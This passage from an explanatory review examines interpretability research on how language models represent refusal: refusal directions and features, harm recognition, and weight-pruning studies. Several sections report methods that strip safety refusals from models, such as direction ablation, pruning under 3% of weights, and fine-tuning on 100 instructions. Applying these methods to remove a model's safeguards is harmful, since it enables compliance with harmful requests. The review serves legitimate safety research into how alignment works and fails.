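| Those tied to harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Those tied to questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

Each set of features mainly affected its own kind of refusal, and disabling random features changed nothing, though the test used at most 20 prompts of each kind. The result for questions about the model itself is also weaker than it looks, because a language model that judged the replies found that outright refusals fell only from 65% to 40%, and polite deflections made up most of the difference. Khindkar and Povarova favour the view that the two kinds of refusal use separate circuits, but disabling the harm features near the end of the model weakened both kinds, so they may share a final step that produces the wording.

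If different kinds of refusal share part of their representation, deleting that part should affect other ways of declining before it affects algebra. The edited Qwen model's behavior fits this prediction, because it named a composer for a tune with no recorded composer instead of saying the composer was unknown.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A model could also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused. At the last token of the request, activations grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered still resembled other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse.

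The researchers then computed a harm direction and a refusal direction, and added each to the activations for harmless requests. Either one could make the model refuse. To tell them apart, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

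Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. However, a flaw in their test came up in the comments on their LessWrong post of the same name. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but a push towards refusal might also produce it, so the test can't distinguish an unchanged judgement from a push towards "No". Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would avoid this problem. The harm direction is also questionable, because *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a similarly computed direction mostly tracked which token the instruction ended with.

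Harmful fine-tuning also supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal, since it reversed the models' refusals but barely changed their internal signal of harmfulness. Some of that signal may predate safety training. In the exploratory post *harmfulness directions in olmo*, harm directions taken from late in a model's initial training had a modest effect on the finished chat model.

If a model represents harm recognition and refusal separately, an edit that deletes only refusal should leave it able to identify harmful content. Kabir and Tiganj's edited Llama model mostly could, but their edited Qwen model became much worse at it. The Qwen edit may have removed some of the model's ability to recognise harm, or its tendency to report it. The Qwen model's mathematics and science scores barely changed, so an edit can make a model worse at identifying harm without impairing its reasoning.

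### Evidence from the weights

Researchers have also looked for refusal in the weights, and their results seem to conflict. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest part of two Llama 2 chat models that is needed for safety but not for other abilities. They scored each weight by its importance for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions.

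Removing the weights most important for refusal eliminated refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model but also cut its average accuracy on six short tests from 58% to about 35%. The edited model did no better than guessing, which would score about 37.5% because three of the tests have two options per question and the other three usually have four.

The result was very different when the edit spared weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions. Removing less than 3% of the weights then made the model comply with nearly all harmful requests, while accuracy stayed above 50%. Accuracy could still have fallen by almost 8 points, or nearly 40% of the model's margin over guessing. But a related edit, which removed directions from the weight matrices instead of single weights, led to compliance with 71% of harmful requests and left accuracy at 58%. So part of what refusal depends on is separable,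 at least from the abilities measured by these tests, none of which required written reasoning.

Ponkshe and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by studying the directions in which safety or alignment training had changed the weights most. When they kept only the part of later weight changes that lay along those directions, training on mathematics improved mathematics more than when they kept random directions, and training on harmful examples made the model more harmful. The weight changes from mathematics training and harmful training also overlapped more than those from alignment training and harmful training. If safety had its own region of the weights, alignment training and harmful training should have overlapped most, since both change safety.

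The two findings are compatible. Ponkshe and colleagues studied the strongest directions, which seem to affect all kinds of behaviour. Wei and colleagues also found that the parts most important for safety were important for everything else, and they isolated refusal only by setting those parts aside. A model could have a small part that only refusal needs and a much larger part that refusal shares with other abilities. Reblitz-Richardson's finding in GPT-OSS-20B fits this, because the refusal signal lay in dimensions whose activations vary little, which a search for the strongest directions would tend to miss.

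*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that safety and helpfulness depend on many of the same neurons but require different patterns of activity in them. Copying the activity of these neurons from a model trained for helpfulness into one trained for safety made the second model more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction did the reverse. The paper proposes that these conflicting requirements cause the alignment tax. But it measured helpfulness, and a model can become less helpful without reasoning any worse.

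Fine-tuning can also remove refusal without changing the weights that matter most for it. Wei and colleagues froze nearly half of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights, those most important for safety, and fine-tuned the rest on 100 ordinary instructions. The model complied with 94% of harmful requests, the same rate as when no weights were frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. If so, the side effects of fine-tuning may reflect those pathways more than how the model originally represented refusal.

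### Why a side effect isn't proof

A refusal edit could reduce reasoning ability even if refusal and reasoning don't share a representation. The deleted direction may contain unrelated content, or the edit may push activations outside their normal range. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested the opposite kind of edit and found that strengthening a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, lowered its scores on tests of facts and reasoning. The paper reports no refusals among the model's answers, and scores fell in every category of MMLU, including subjects unlikely to prompt a refusal. The steered model also chose option C far more often than any other, which looks more like general disruption than damage to something that refusal and reasoning share.

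Intact scores don't prove that refusal and reasoning are separate either. A short multiple-choice test could miss an overlap that matters only in a long derivation. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same, so their difference shows only near a magnet. Scores could also stay intact because another part of the model takes over from the deleted one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites work by Prakash and colleagues on refusal features that stay inactive until researchers suppress others, and reasoning could have similar backups.

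Even if an edit removes refusal and leaves reasoning intact, the two may still share a component. Suppose both depend on one signal whose normal strength is 10, and refusal needs at least 8 while reasoning needs at least 3. Lowering the signal to 5 removes refusal and spares reasoning. If the requirements were swapped, the same edit would remove reasoning and spare refusal. But in a single model, no pair of requirements allows one edit of this signal to remove only refusal and another to remove only reasoning.

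### A two-way test

Stronger evidence would therefore need two edits of the same model, one that harms only refusal and one that harms only reasoning. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes a similar test of whether a model uses the same internal value to output a colour and to apply a rule. In a small Qwen model, one edit changed the output colour but not the rule's result, and another did the reverse. In a Falcon model, each edit always changed its target, but it also changed the other answer in 49% of cases for one edit and 29% for the other. Partial separation of this kind suggests that two processes differ but interact.

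For refusal, the two halves of the evidence come from different models. In Young's tests, editing Mistral Small 3.2 harmed only refusal. The closest evidence of the reverse, harm to another ability but not to refusal, comes from García-Ferrero and colleagues. Their edit lowered an 80-billion-parameter reasoning model's engineering score, while the model still refused 99% of harmful requests. But they designed the edit to preserve those refusals and remove political ones. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests could also have weakened somewhat, because a model can become less inclined to refuse plainly harmful requests and still refuse nearly all of them.

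A proper test would include borderline requests, where weakened refusal would show, and mathematics problems hard enough to reveal a loss of reasoning ability. It would count only fluent refusals, since a model that can no longer write coherently hasn't kept its ability to refuse. Success in both directions would rule out a single shared signal like the one in the example, but refusal and reasoning could still share some parts.

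### Which explanation fits the measured costs?

Removing refusal from chat models does little harm to their reasoning, so the two don't overlap so much that removing refusal always damages reasoning. That is all this result rules out. It is equally consistent with refusal being represented as one direction, a cone of directions, or a shared core with more specific parts. The refusal that remains after an edit is better evidence for choosing among these. If refusal were a single direction, it would be hard to explain why deleting several independent directions removes more of it, or why one kind of refusal can weaken while another persists. Refusal is therefore more likely to consist of several signals with a common core than of one direction.

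Larger side effects in reasoning models are harder to interpret. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal in these models is less cleanly separable from general abilities "via a single linear direction", but several well-chosen directions might still separate them. If a model represents refusal with several signals, deleting one poorly chosen direction could leave many refusals in place and still harm reasoning, even if refusal and reasoning are represented separately.

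Yang and colleagues found that one distilled reasoning model also refuses partly through its chain of thought, so an edit to such models may have to stay active throughout the reasoning. Small errors could then build up and cause larger losses than in chat models, even if both kinds of model represent refusal similarly. This is probably the best explanation for now, because it doesn't require reasoning models to represent refusal in a new way.

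GPT-OSS-20B is the most likely exception, because OpenAI trained it by deliberative alignment. If that training made refusal and reasoning rely on the same mechanisms, GPT-OSS-20B should lose more reasoning ability than the distilled models when edits remove the same amount of refusal and their chains of thought are equally long.
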